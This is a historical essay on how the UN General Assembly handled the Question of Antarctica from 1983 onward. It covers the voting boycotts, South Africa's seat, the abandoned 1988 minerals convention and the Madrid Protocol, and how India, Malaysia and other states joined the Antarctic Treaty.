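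Zain said that Malaysia would not press the proposal that year, but he spent much of his speech defending it. Some feared that a committee would undermine the treaty, and he replied that two years of UN discussion seemed to have strengthened it. The consultative parties had first offered observer seats in 1983, and in May 1984 they extended them to the minerals talks. The timing supports his claim, although these seats carried no vote.

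He also suspected that many of the objectors simply thought the UN should not deal with Antarctica at all. Woolcott, speaking for the consultative parties, came close to confirming this when he ruled out any wording that called for "alternative or parallel mechanisms" and advised countries with a genuine interest to join the treaty. Brazil, also a consultative party, opposed any new UN body on Antarctica. Sri Lanka still wanted a committee and thought that merely taking note of the study would be an anticlimax.

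The consultative parties and their critics agreed that governments had not had time to consider the study. Malaysia and several other states submitted a draft resolution thanking the Secretary-General and putting Antarctica on the 1985 agenda. The First Committee and then the Assembly adopted it without a vote, as resolution 39/152. Beck, in *The United Nations' Study on Antarctica, 1984*, judges that it was little advance on the 1983 resolution and merely put off a decision for another year. But Hayashi noticed that critics more readily admitted the treaty's achievements in their speeches and tended to ask for changes to the treaty rather than a replacement. The consultative parties had offered observer seats and more information, but no share in decisions.

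## The votes most treaty parties refused to join, 1985–1993

The General Assembly adopted its resolutions on Antarctica without a vote in 1983 and 1984, but held roll-call votes in 1985. Nobody voted against that year's three resolutions. Most treaty members instead announced that they were not participating, and they continued to do so until 1993. Over those years the critics mainly demanded that the consultative parties exclude South Africa from their meetings, let the UN into those meetings, and stop negotiating rules for mining.

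### How consensus broke

On 2 December 1985 the First Committee had three draft resolutions to vote on, according to the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 55th Meeting* (1985). Malaysia's ambassador, Zain, presented one that asked the Secretary-General to expand the 1984 study to cover the information the consultative parties gave the UN, the role of UN agencies and other organisations in the treaty system, and what the Law of the Sea Convention meant for the Southern Ocean. Zain said he meant the ocean broadly, including the continental shelf and the sea floor, where the case for common heritage was strongest.

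Pakistan presented a draft on minerals. It affirmed that nobody should appropriate Antarctic resources and that any exploitation should be under international management, with the benefits shared equitably. It also invited the consultative parties to inform the Secretary-General about their minerals talks. The African states submitted the remaining draft, which urged the consultative parties to exclude South Africa from their meetings.

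Zain had tried to agree on a single text with Woolcott, who negotiated for the consultative parties. Woolcott kept a compromise draft before the committee until the last moment, in case Malaysia accepted it, and then withdrew it. Zain described the remaining differences as small but significant, without listing them. The law of the sea was probably one of them, because a UN study of the Antarctic seabed would have raised the question of whether the claimant states had any rights there.

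Beck (1986), in *Antarctica at the United Nations, 1985*, found that the debate differed little from those of previous years. But the critics had become less willing to drop demands from a resolution. In 1983 the African states had agreed not to press an amendment about South Africa. In July 1985 the Organization of African Unity declared Antarctica the common heritage of mankind, and that autumn its members insisted on a text of their own.

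Woolcott blamed the sponsors for abandoning a tradition of consensus. But the tradition was only two years old, and it let the consultative parties veto any request the Assembly might make of them. Malaysia had accepted a factual study in 1983 and a postponement in 1984, and could not expect much more from consensus.

### Why the parties did not vote no

Woolcott asked for roll-call votes so that the record would show who was not participating. On Malaysia's draft, 35 delegations announced that they were not participating. Of these, 26 were treaty parties. The other nine included Greece, Israel, Colombia, and the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own UN seats. Reuters called this an "unusual move" in The Press' *Vote declined* (1985).

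Woolcott publicly justified the refusal by saying that consensus was the only realistic basis for discussing Antarctica at the UN. He also warned that the consultative parties would reconsider taking part at all unless the sponsors restored consensus. A later Reuters report, The Press' *All should benefit from Ice* (1985), said the refusal expressed disdain for what many of the parties regarded as an unwarranted intrusion. Voting no would have meant accepting that the question was a proper one for the Assembly to decide, which many of the parties did not accept.

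Not voting also had a practical advantage, because the parties would have lost. Malaysia's draft received 80 votes in committee and 96 in the full Assembly. Even if the Assembly had required a two-thirds majority, opponents would have needed 49 votes to block the draft. The 33 states that announced non-participation in committee and again cast no vote in the Assembly would have had only 44, even if all eleven abstainers had joined them.

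The tactic also kept the coalition together, because its members did not have to agree on why they objected. India and Argentina belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement and would have found it hard to vote against sharing benefits with poorer countries. Western governments did not want to be recorded as defending South Africa's seat. Refusing to vote may have had some legal value too, because nobody could cite the resolutions as evidence that the states active in Antarctica accepted common heritage.

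The disadvantage of refusing to vote was that the critics won every vote unopposed, and a newspaper reader could easily mistake 96 to 0 for unanimous world opinion. Canada, which had not yet joined the treaty, abstained. Its representative, Kirsch, called the drafts unproductive and said they were creating a gap between the treaty's members and everyone else.

### The voting record

The table gives the main resolutions for which the UN published vote totals. "Not voting" includes every UN member that neither voted nor abstained, whatever the reason. For most years this figure is the UN's membership at the time minus the recorded votes. The 1989 figures are from the First Committee, and the rest are from the full Assembly.

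| Year | Resolution | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 40/156 A | Expanded UN study | 96 | 0 | 11 | 52 |
| 1985 | 40/156 B | Sharing the benefits of minerals | 92 | 0 | 14 | 53 |
| 1985 | 40/156 C | Exclusion of South Africa | 100 | 0 | 12 | 47 |
| 1986 | 41/88 A | Information for the UN | 94 | 0 | 12 | 53 |
| 1987 | 42/46 A | Exclusion of South Africa | 122 | 0 | 9 | 28 |
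| 1987 | 42/46 B | UN access and a halt to minerals talks | 100 | 0 | 10 | 49 |
| 1988 | 43/83 A | UN access and minerals | 100 | 0 | 6 | 53 |
| 1988 | 43/83 B | Exclusion of South Africa | 111 | 0 | 10 | 38 |
| 1989 | Committee draft A | Exclusion of South Africa | 94 | 0 | 6 | 59 |
| 1989 | Committee draft B | Information and the environment | 85 | 0 | 7 | 67 |
| 1990 | 45/78 A | General resolution | 98 | 0 | 7 | 54 |
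| 1991 | 46/41 A | General resolution | 94 | 0 | 7 | 65 |
| 1992 | 47/57 | General resolution, including South Africa | 96 | 1 | 9 | 73 |
| 1993 | 48/80 | General resolution | 96 | 0 | 7 | 81 |

Not every state in the last column was boycotting the vote. Of the 52 states that did not vote on resolution 40/156 A, 29 belonged to the treaty, including South Africa, which could not vote because the Assembly had barred its delegation since 1974. Only 33 of the 52 had announced in committee that they would not participate. The other 19 included Soviet allies such as Cuba, Mongolia and Vietnam, which may have been following Moscow's lead, and Dominica, Grenada and Saint Kitts and Nevis, whose tiny missions often missed votes. New UN members, such as the former Soviet republics, also account for much of the column's growth after 1990.

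Three treaty members did not follow the group on that resolution. Peru and Romania, both non-consultative parties, voted yes, and China, which had become a consultative party two months earlier, abstained. India cast no vote. Peru's representative, Rivera, said the text only sought more information and did not interfere with the treaty. China's representative, Huang, wanted to avoid confrontation until the two groups could agree again.

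By 1990 this dissent had disappeared, and no treaty member voted for that year's general resolution or abstained on it. Canada and Austria, which had both abstained in 1985, had since joined the treaty and did not participate. In 1991 three non-consultative parties, Colombia, Guatemala and Papua New Guinea, voted yes, but five years of large majorities had not persuaded any consultative party to take part.

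### South Africa's seat

The demand to exclude South Africa won the most support. South Africa was one of the treaty's twelve original signatories, and in the 1980s its government still denied the black majority a vote in national elections. Nigeria's representative, Mgbokwere, pointed out that the consultative parties justified their work by the purposes of the UN Charter. He could not see how including a government that attacked its neighbours and defied the UN served those purposes. Burundi's representative, Bwakira, speaking for the African states, said they did not intend to attack the treaty itself.

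The question divided the consultative parties. In the 1985 committee vote, India and China supported the African draft, although neither had voted for the other two drafts. By 1989, Argentina, Brazil and Peru had joined them. Romania voted for exclusion both times. The Soviet Union and its other European allies regularly condemned apartheid but did not participate in either vote, so they evidently put protecting the treaty first. Botswana and Lesotho, which depended heavily on South Africa's economy, also stayed out of the 1985 vote, so non-participation did not always mean loyalty to the treaty.

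In 1987 the resolution passed by 122 votes to none. According to *No consensus on Antarctica*, 24 delegations announced they were not participating, so about four other members did not vote but made no announcement.

Britain explained its refusal in Parliament (Hansard, 1986). Tim Eggar, a Foreign Office minister, said that his government abhorred South Africa's racial policies, but that these had no connection with the treaty's purposes or with what South Africa did in Antarctica. He also said that the consultative parties that had voted for exclusion had indicated that doing so would make no practical difference to their treaty obligations towards South Africa. If so, their votes were a protest against apartheid and gave the African states little hope of getting South Africa excluded.

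The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and apartheid did not breach any of its articles. An amendment to allow expulsion would have needed the consent of every consultative party, including South Africa. The other consultative parties could have refused to meet with South Africa, but measures still required the approval of every state entitled to attend, so South Africa could have blocked their decisions even while excluded.

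Security was another argument for keeping South Africa in the treaty. South Africa was secretly building nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and the treaty obliged it not to test them in Antarctica and to open its Antarctic station to inspection. This was a good reason not to push it out of the treaty, but a weaker reason to keep it in the meetings, since a state can lose its place at a meeting and still have to obey the rules.

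The political objections to Belarus in 2024 weaken Eggar's argument that a member's other policies were irrelevant. Although refusing a new applicant is legally much easier than removing a founder, both objections concerned conduct outside Antarctica.

The consultative parties never excluded South Africa. In 1992 the Assembly asked them only to prevent the country from "participating fully" until it had a non-racial democratic government, according to the United Nations. South Africa held its first election open to all races in April 1994, which removed the reason for the demand, and the Assembly returned to consensus that December.

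### UN access and the fear of wrecking the treaty

The demand for UN access grew in stages. In 1985 the Assembly wanted a study of the information it received. In 1986 it asked the consultative parties to keep the Secretary-General fully informed, so that the UN could become the central repository for papers on Antarctica. In 1987 and again in 1988, it called on the parties to invite the Secretary-General or his representative to all their meetings, including the minerals talks.

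The parties chose what to send to the United Nations. In July 1989, for example, France passed on a press release from a preparatory meeting in Paris, and the United Nations listed it among the documents for that year's debate. The parties did not admit the Secretary-General to their meetings in these years, although they later opened them more widely.

The treaty parties feared that UN involvement would wreck a system that worked. Eggar told Parliament that the treaty had kept Antarctica free of conflict, and that the Assembly was trying to interfere with the treaty's operation and membership. He also thought the resolutions set an unwelcome precedent for other treaties negotiated outside the UN. Reuters reported that the parties saw the treaty as one of the few successful agreements between countries with different ideologies and levels of development.

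This fear had a serious basis. If a majority in the Assembly had taken over decisions, the claimant states would have had to defend or give up the territorial claims that Article IV let them leave unsettled. Some might have left the treaty, which could not have required them to keep Antarctica demilitarised once they left. The critics could not promise that a new system would keep both superpowers and all seven claimants as members.

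But a UN observer could not have outvoted anyone. The consultative parties had been admitting the treaty's other members as observers since 1983 without harm to Article IV. They could reasonably worry that demands for a vote would follow, since Malaysia had said openly that it wanted a different system in the long run. They could still have refused those demands, as they were already rejecting the Assembly's resolutions. Their argument was strong against majority rule, which several critics did want, but it was a weak reason to deny the Secretary-General a seat at meetings and copies of the papers.

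Turkey, still outside the treaty, took a position between the two. Its representative, Gezer, thought that the Antarctic system needed to adapt to the interests of all countries, but that resolutions without consensus would not achieve this. The record partly supports him, because eight years of such resolutions did not get the Secretary-General into a treaty meeting.

### The minerals convention of 1988

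The consultative parties had begun formal talks on minerals in 1982. Christopher Beeby, a New Zealand diplomat, chaired the talks and circulated his own drafts, which the governments revised over six years of meetings.

Saeed, who presented Pakistan's minerals draft in 1985, complained that a few states were negotiating in private over a matter that concerned all mankind. He had also heard that the claimant states (he counted eight, but there were seven) wanted a privileged position in the new system. In 1986 the Assembly asked for a moratorium on the talks (Beck, *The United Nations and Antarctica 1986*). Eight days later, Eggar told Parliament that Britain welcomed the progress at a recent negotiating session in Tokyo. On 30 November 1987 the Assembly voted 100 to none to call for a halt until every country could take part fully. The consultative parties finished the Convention on the Regulation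 of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in Wellington on 2 June 1988.

The convention did not open Antarctica to mining at once. It set out several steps:

1. A company could prospect without prior permission, provided that a member state sponsored it and gave notice.
2. Before anyone could explore for a particular deposit, a commission had to agree by consensus to open the area.
3. A regulatory committee of ten states would then supervise that area. Four seats went to claimant states, including any that claimed the area itself, and six to states without claims, including the United States and the Soviet Union.
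4. To approve an operator's plans, the committee needed a two-thirds majority that included most of the claimants and most of the others.

The commission could not open an area without enough information to judge the environmental risks, and any member could block the opening. Despite these strict conditions, environmental groups objected that a permit system would attract companies to a continent that had no mines.

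Saeed was right about the privileges of the claimant states, which received guaranteed seats on the committees. The convention also kept the treaty's two tiers of membership. Every existing consultative party had a seat on the commission, while other states had to do relevant research or sponsor mining to get one. The convention required adequate representation on each committee only for developing countries that were already on the commission. It gave no share of the mining proceeds to states that stayed outside it.

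### How Australia and France stopped it

The convention could take effect only after sixteen consultative parties had ratified it, including every state needed to set up the committees for all parts of Antarctica. In practice, this required all seven claimant states to ratify, so any one of them could block the convention.

On 22 May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the minerals convention and would instead seek an agreement to protect the Antarctic environment and ban mining. This reversed the position of Australia's diplomats, who had spent years negotiating the convention.

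Environmental groups had campaigned hard against the convention, and several events that year helped them. In January an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked about 600,000 litres of fuel. In March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. On 13 May, nine days before Hawke's announcement, Green candidates won five seats in Tasmania's state parliament, and Hawke's Labor Party needed their support to govern there.

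Sovereignty was a motive as well as concern for the environment. Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, had objected to the convention partly because it weakened Australia's control over minerals in the sector it claimed. A mining ban was easier for him to accept than a system in which other governments helped decide who could mine there. Australia also gave up little by accepting a ban, since nobody had found a deposit worth mining, and the collapse in oil prices in 1986 had made drilling under Antarctic ice even less attractive.

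In France the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau led the campaign, and his petition against the convention eventually gathered more than a million signatures. The French government also turned against the convention, and in August 1989 Hawke and Prime Minister Michel Rocard issued a joint statement in favour of a comprehensive environmental agreement. New Zealand, whose diplomat had steered the negotiations, gave up on ratification early in 1990, and no country ever ratified the convention.

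Britain and the United States took longer to give up the option of mining. But in November 1990, the US Congress barred Americans from mining in Antarctica while negotiations on a lasting ban continued. The consultative parties began those negotiations in Chile that month and signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection in Madrid on 4 October 1991.

Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, but the consultative parties can lift it at any time if they all agree. From 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any of them may also call a conference to review the ban. Ending it there would require the votes of a majority of the parties, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. Three quarters of the current consultative parties would then have to ratify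 the change, including all 26 of the 1991 group, and binding rules on mining would have to be in place first. At the insistence of the United States, the protocol also lets a party withdraw if an adopted change has not taken effect within three years.

### What caused the ban

The critics at the UN can claim some credit for the ban, but the order of events makes it unlikely that they were the main cause. The consultative parties ignored two calls to halt the talks and completed the convention. It collapsed a year later, after voters and campaigners in Australia and France turned against it.

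The Assembly had not originally asked for a ban either. Its 1985 resolution affirmed how states should manage and share the exploitation of Antarctic resources, which implied that exploitation might take place. In 1986 and 1987 it wanted a moratorium on the talks, and the aim in 1987 was to let every country join them. The Assembly supported a ban on prospecting and mining in December 1989, seven months after Hawke began arguing for one.

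The strongest case for UN influence is that it was indirect. The yearly debates drew attention to talks that the parties had begun in private, and environmental groups could use that attention. Malaysia also helped these groups through its 1985 draft, which asked the Secretary-General to seek the cooperation of non-governmental organisations. Zain named Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the World Wildlife Fund among them. While the consultative parties were writing rules for mining, they had to explain why they should divide the proceeds among themselves. A mining ban freed them from this dispute, their most embarrassing one with the critics, because there would be no proceeds to divide.

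This may have made a ban more attractive to some governments, but it does not explain why Australia and France, which had both refused to participate in the UN votes, moved first. Domestic politics explains their change of mind better than the resolutions do. Both governments faced pressure from their own citizens, much of it from environmental groups, and they had little to lose by giving way because Antarctic minerals had low value.

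Under the consultative parties' own rules, two governments' refusals were then enough to end the convention. Malaysia had criticised the system for letting a few governments veto what everyone else wanted, but in 1989 such a veto did more to stop mining than the Assembly's votes had. A different government could have used the same power to block the protocol, and for several months in 1991 it looked as if the United States might.

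### Why the critics still objected

Malaysia and its supporters welcomed the end of the minerals convention but not the way it was replaced. The consultative parties had again written the rules without the states outside the treaty. In December 1991, two months after the parties signed the protocol, 94 countries voted for another critical resolution.

The critics also wanted a permanent ban. The Madrid ban continues unless the members go through the difficult procedure for lifting it, though many people have since wrongly said that it expires in 2048. The American exit clause is a more serious weakness. If a large majority voted to allow mining and one of the 1991 group refused to ratify the change, the states that wanted to mine could eventually leave the protocol. But a UN treaty would probably have needed an exit too, or the states most interested in mining might not have joined.

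Zainal had asked in 1983 who would check whether states obeyed their environmental rules, and the protocol still left this largely to the states themselves. It requires environmental assessments and creates a committee of experts, but the committee only gives advice. The members inspect one another's stations and must punish their own citizens for violations. In 1991 the treaty had no permanent secretariat.

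The protocol needed ratification by all 26 consultative parties and did not take effect until January 1998. Until then, the mining ban depended on political promises. Even after that, it bound only the states that joined, so a company from an outside country could have mined in the unclaimed sector without putting its government in breach of a treaty. The consultative parties therefore had a practical reason to want Malaysia in the treaty system.

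## How India, Malaysia and other critics joined the treaty

India joined the Antarctic Treaty on 19 August 1983, eight days after Malaysia asked for a UN debate, and it had a vote by 12 September. Malaysia joined on 31 October 2011 and still has no vote. The consultative parties gave Brazil a vote on the same day as India, and they gave votes to thirteen more states before Malaysia joined. Over the same period, they also let the treaty's other members watch their meetings and published more of their papers.

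### India's 24 days without a vote

India's first expedition landed on 9 January 1982 in Queen Maud Land, which Norway claims. Mahathir did not raise Antarctica at the UN until that September, so India cannot have started its programme in response to Malaysia. At first India did not say whether it wanted to join the treaty. Whitehead reported in The Press that month (*Indian interest in Antarctic research*) that even the Indian High Commission in Wellington did not know. India and China were then the only countries outside the treaty with scientists working in Antarctica.

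According to Lackenbauer (2013), India tried and failed to make Antarctica part of the common heritage of mankind during the law of the sea negotiations, and then concluded that it had to join the treaty states to influence them. India was interested in the continent's minerals, and as a leader of the Non-Aligned Movement it did not want a few rich countries to exploit them alone.

This account fits the way India joined. According to Pannatier's *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* (1994), India is the only state to have considered itself entitled to a vote on the day it acceded. It had already sent two expeditions, so it could claim to meet the activity requirement at once. Poland had waited sixteen years for a vote, and Brazil eight.

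It is harder to tell whether Malaysia's request made India hurry. The consultative parties were due to consider applications in Canberra on 12 September, the day before their regular meeting opened, and the following one was two years away. That deadline is enough to explain why India acceded in August. Malaysia's request may have given India another reason to meet it, since a UN debate was now likely and a vote would give India more influence over the treaty states' response.

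The consultative parties moved unusually fast. Under the procedure they had adopted for Poland in 1977, they could take up to twelve months to convene a special meeting on an application, but they approved India's within 24 days of its accession. They had the UN in mind at the time. Australia's *Discussion of Antarctica in the United Nations* (1983), an informal note for the Canberra meeting, is dated 12 September, and Australia revised it the next day. Two weeks later the parties added a plaque honouring India's first expedition, which had taken place only twenty months earlier, to their list of historic monuments.

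None of this proves that the UN debate decided any government's position on India. But Pannatier thinks the parties relaxed their standards to admit India and Brazil, in response to critics who called the group exclusive. The parties had usually expected an applicant to have a station, but neither country had one when they considered its application. Pannatier also judges that India and Brazil had done significantly less research than Poland and West Germany, the first two states to gain votes under Article IX(2).

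The parties were more lenient than usual in admitting both countries, but they stayed within the treaty's terms. The treaty accepts an expedition as evidence of substantial research, and both countries had sent expeditions. The parties benefited from the admissions almost immediately, when New Zealand and Chile cited them in the First Committee that November.

### What the critics lost

China joined the treaty in June 1983 and gained a vote on 7 October 1985, the same day as Uruguay, which had been a member since 1980. India and China together had well over a third of the world's population. After 1985 it was much harder to describe the consultative parties as a club of rich countries, although they were still only 18 of the UN's 159 members.

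As a new consultative party, India continued to ask for a more open system but "robustly defended" the treaty's management of Antarctica, Lackenbauer writes. China and Peru had broken with the rest of the treaty group over Malaysia's resolution in 1985, but by 1990, when both were consultative parties, neither did so.

Gaining a vote in the treaty system may have changed these governments' interests, because each now had a veto to protect. But states that already valued the treaty were also the most likely to invest in research and apply, so the vote may explain less of their later loyalty than it seems to.

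The new admissions deprived the critics of possible leaders more than of supporters. Malaysia's resolutions still attracted over ninety votes a year, many from African states, to which the admissions offered little. South Africa is still the only African country on the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat's list of members. Nigeria, which an American diplomat had named in 1983 as a possible new member, never joined.

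### Stations built for a vote

Critics said the activity requirement was too expensive for poor countries. It may also have encouraged states to build stations that were not needed for science. The table lists every state that gained a vote between 1977 and 1990 and the southern summer in which each opened its first station. The dates when states gained their votes are from Pannatier.

| State | First station | Location | Vote |
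|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1976–77 | South Shetland Islands | July 1977 |
| West Germany | 1980–81 | Queen Maud Land | March 1981 |
| Brazil | 1983–84 | South Shetland Islands | September 1983 |
| India | 1983–84 | Queen Maud Land | September 1983 |
| China | 1984–85 | South Shetland Islands | October 1985 |
| Uruguay | 1984–85 | South Shetland Islands | October 1985 |
| East Germany | 1975–76 | Queen Maud Land | October 1987 |
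| Italy | 1986–87 | Victoria Land | October 1987 |
| Spain | 1987–88 | South Shetland Islands | September 1988 |
| Sweden | 1987–88 | Queen Maud Land | September 1988 |
| Finland | 1988–89 | Queen Maud Land | October 1989 |
| Peru | 1988–89 | South Shetland Islands | October 1989 |
| South Korea | 1987–88 | South Shetland Islands | October 1989 |
| Ecuador | 1989–90 | South Shetland Islands | November 1990 |
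| Netherlands | None | | November 1990 |

Ten of the fifteen countries gained their vote within a year of opening a station. They may have built the stations for the vote, but a country that was serious about polar research would also have built a station and then applied. The locations are more suspicious, because eight of the fourteen stations are in the South Shetlands, a small group of islands off the Antarctic Peninsula that ships can reach easily from South America. Six of those eight are on a single island, King George. A government choosing a site purely for its scientific value would have had good reason to look somewhere with fewer stations nearby.

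Ecuador is the clearest case. In October 1989 the consultative parties could not agree that its research met the requirement. Ecuador opened a station on 2 March 1990, and the parties admitted it that November. Its polar research is unlikely to have improved greatly in one summer, so the station probably did much to change their decision. Pannatier doubts the quality of Ecuador, Peru and Uruguay's research, and notes that Argentina and Chile supported all three countries.

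Governments had reasons besides the vote to build stations. Latin American governments hoped for future resources and believed that their proximity gave them a special interest in the continent. Brazil and India went ahead with their stations after they had gained votes.

By the mid-1980s the consultative parties were worried about stations being crowded together. In 1985 they recommended that countries with stations close to one another consult, to avoid disrupting research and causing cumulative damage to the environment. In 1989 they urged any government planning a station to fully evaluate its environmental effects first. In 1990 they removed some of the incentive to build stations by admitting the Netherlands, which did research in many parts of Antarctica and planned to rent space at Poland's station.

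The Dutch precedent has had less effect than Pannatier hoped. Only Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia have gained votes since, in 1998, 2004 and 2014, and all three had stations. Ukraine got its station more cheaply, by taking over a British base in 1996. The guidelines that the parties adopted in 2017 give weight to published research, but their 2024 report records that some parties still objected that Canada had recorded few "national operational activities". Shibata points out that these are different tests. A country can do well on the first by sending scientists to other countries' stations, while the second favours countries with their own facilities.

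### Seats, papers and a secretariat

The consultative parties also made their system more open to states without a vote. They first offered observer seats to the non-consultative parties at Canberra in 1983, and made the seats permanent in 1985. Pannatier attributes the 1983 invitation to the growing number of non-consultative parties and their wish to be more involved. These parties were already acting as a group at Canberra, where the papers listed in the University of Tasmania's *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM) documents* include a "Statement of acceding parties". The invitation came before the UN General Assembly had debated Antarctica, so it was not a response to a formal UN demand.

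The treaty parties agreed to the new policy on documents on 27 September 1983, four days after the UN General Assembly sent the Question of Antarctica to the First Committee. The text is in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Measures Approved or Recommended Under Article IX* (1983). The host of each meeting would send the meeting's report and documents to every invited member, and a copy of the final report to the UN Secretary-General. The parties also agreed to update their public handbook after each meeting.

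The parties were more cautious about working papers. A delegation could mark an information document for publication, but any consultative party could block its release by objecting. The documents on which the parties based their decisions stayed confidential until they agreed to release them. These arrangements partly met the Assembly's request for full information, which came three years later, in 1986, but the parties still controlled what outsiders saw.

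In 1987 the parties changed their rules so that international organisations could send experts to their meetings. This partly answered the complaint that UN agencies had no access, but it fell well short of the General Assembly's demand that year for the Secretary-General to attend. The parties preferred to invite technical bodies, which could advise them without claiming to represent the world's governments.

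The treaty's secretariat opened in Buenos Aires in 2004. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a small secretariat twenty years earlier, but wanted it inside the UN, while the Buenos Aires office works for the consultative parties. Rivalry between the claimant states did much to delay the office's creation. Pannatier writes that Argentina, Australia and Chile originally resisted any formal organisation because it might look like a step towards internationalising the continent. Britain later objected for years to having the office in Argentina.

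In 1987 Zain had described the consultative parties' powers as exclusive, total and unaccountable. The new arrangements made the parties somewhat more accountable, because outsiders could now learn more about their decisions. The arrangements did not change who made those decisions or how much the parties claimed to regulate.

Pannatier thinks it is fair that only the consultative parties make decisions, because they have practical experience of Antarctica and have managed it peacefully. He quotes a Swiss lawyer, Lucius Caflisch, who accepted the two tiers for scientific matters but called them discriminatory once the parties were making rules on the environment. Zain had made a similar distinction in 1984, but his concerned minerals rather than the environment.

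### The end of the UN debates

In December 1994 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on Antarctica without a vote for the first time in ten years. The end of apartheid and the agreement to ban mining had removed two of the critics' main grievances.

The resolution (49/80) shows how much Malaysia and its supporters had given up. It recognises that the treaty furthers the purposes of the UN Charter and commends the mining ban. It does not call Antarctica the common heritage of mankind or ask for a change in the treaty's voting rules. The Assembly no longer asked for a seat for the Secretary-General, and instead wanted the parties to invite the head of the UN Environment Programme "to assist them in the substantive work".

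The critics did gain something, because the treaty parties that had refused to vote on earlier resolutions now accepted one that welcomed their reports to the Secretary-General and asked for more. Beck (1995), in *The United Nations and Antarctica, 1994*, doubted that the settlement would last and thought it might only have hidden the disagreement. The parties would still accept only a limited UN role within the treaty system.

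After 1994 the Assembly took up Antarctica less often, first in 1996 and then every three years. By the time Beck wrote *Twenty years on* (2004), ten years of consensus had made his assessment more favourable to the treaty. He wrote that the consensus rested on a broader appreciation of the treaty's merits, though the critics, led by Malaysia, had "never gone away".

In 2005 the Assembly decided to "remain seized of the matter", which let it return to Antarctica later but set no date, and it has not debated the item since. In the 2005 debate Malaysia's representative, Hamidon Ali, still called the continent the common heritage of mankind, although Malaysian scientists were by then working at the treaty states' stations.

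### Malaysia as a guest and then a member

New Zealand offered Malaysian scientists the use of its Scott Base in 1996, and Malaysia's cabinet approved their participation in November 1997, according to *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em* (Chiang, Ferrar and colleagues, 2012), a student report on Malaysia's accession. Malaysia began a national research programme in 1999 with an expedition alongside New Zealand, and three years later it set up a research centre to coordinate the universities' work, according to The Star's *Why Malaysia has a stake in preserving Antarctica* (2024).

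Mahathir, still prime minister, visited the Antarctic Peninsula in the summer of 2001–02. In September 2002, the treaty parties invited Malaysia to observe their meeting in Warsaw, the first such invitation they had given to a state outside the treaty. Australia had signed a cooperation agreement with Malaysia's Academy of Sciences the month before. Jackson, who managed treaty matters for Australia's Antarctic programme, wrote in *Malaysia attends Treaty meeting* that the parties wanted Malaysia to understand how the treaty worked and were doing what they could to encourage interested states to join.

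Malaysia's cabinet announced on 25 August 2011 that the country would join the treaty. The Antarctic Sun's *Growing membership* cites the Malaysian news agency Bernama as saying that Malaysia hoped to become a consultative party later. Asian Scientist's *Malaysia To Accede To 1959 Antarctic Treaty & Madrid Protocol* (2011) gives another reason, that Malaysia could now run its own expeditions instead of sending researchers with other countries. Malaysia could legally have done so already. India had sent two expeditions before joining, and Pakistan did research in Antarctica before joining in 2012. Malaysia lacked its own ships, aircraft and station, which membership did not provide.

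One explanation of Malaysia's change of course, given by Tepper and Haward (2005) in *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*, rests mainly on domestic politics. They credit Vision 2020, Mahathir's programme to make Malaysia a developed country by 2020, with increasing scientific interest in Antarctica. They also stress Mahathir's personal role, from the 1982 challenge to a 2004 recommendation that Malaysia join the treaty.

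According to Chiang and colleagues, Hamzah (2010), in *Malaysia and the Southern Ocean*, gives more weight to what the treaty parties did. In his view, the Madrid Protocol gave Malaysia a good way to end its UN campaign, because Malaysia could treat the mining ban as a sign that the campaign had succeeded. He thinks the real shift came with the cabinet's 1997 decision, after New Zealand's offer. The success of the scientists who went south then made it easier for politicians to accept closer involvement. He adds that Najib Razak, prime minister from 2009, wanted to show the United States that Malaysia now had a more practical approach to Antarctica.

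The two accounts are compatible. Hamzah explains better why Malaysia could stop opposing the treaty without admitting defeat, and Tepper and Haward explain why it wanted a research programme. The mining ban alone cannot have changed Malaysia's position, since Malaysia kept seeking critical resolutions until 1993. The change did not depend on Mahathir's retirement in 2003 either, because he was in office when the cabinet approved the research and when Malaysia observed the Warsaw meeting. Neither account explains well why seven years passed between the recommendation to join and the accession.

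New Zealand and Australia drew Malaysia into the treaty through scientific cooperation, much as the parties had welcomed India in 1983. India had more bargaining power because it ran its own expeditions, led the Non-Aligned Movement, and joined just before a UN debate that worried the treaty states. By the time Malaysia joined in 2011, the UN debates had ended.

### Who has a vote in 2026

The treaty now has 29 consultative and 29 non-consultative parties. The consultative parties made up about 10 per cent of the UN's membership in late 1983 and make up 15 per cent today. Of the twelve states that sponsored Malaysia's 1983 resolution, only Turkey, Malaysia and Pakistan have joined, and none of the three has a vote. Antigua and Barbuda never joined.

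Many members without a vote make little use of their right to attend. Only 15 of the 29 sent representatives to the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). Some absent governments may have no interest in Antarctica, while others may see little point in attending a meeting where they cannot vote.

The meetings are still mostly closed. Daily Maverick (2025), a South African news site, quotes the rule that the opening session is public and the others are private unless the parties decide otherwise. Walters (2026) reported in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pressed for more openness in 2026, and that the parties published their minutes within a month, possibly faster than ever before. But they agreed on no new rules to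 open the meetings themselves, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*.

No state has gained a vote since Czechia in 2014. Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021, and Ferrada describes how the two applications became linked. Ukraine, a consultative party, blocks Belarus for supporting Russia's invasion, while Russia and China block Canada. Each refusal has made the other more likely, even though the two countries' research is unrelated.

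The scientific objections don't fit past practice very well. The Netherlands had no station when the parties admitted it, but Russia still objects that Canada has none. Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center complained in 2024 that Belarus had only a seasonal station, but Sweden, Finland and Peru have votes and also run only seasonal stations.

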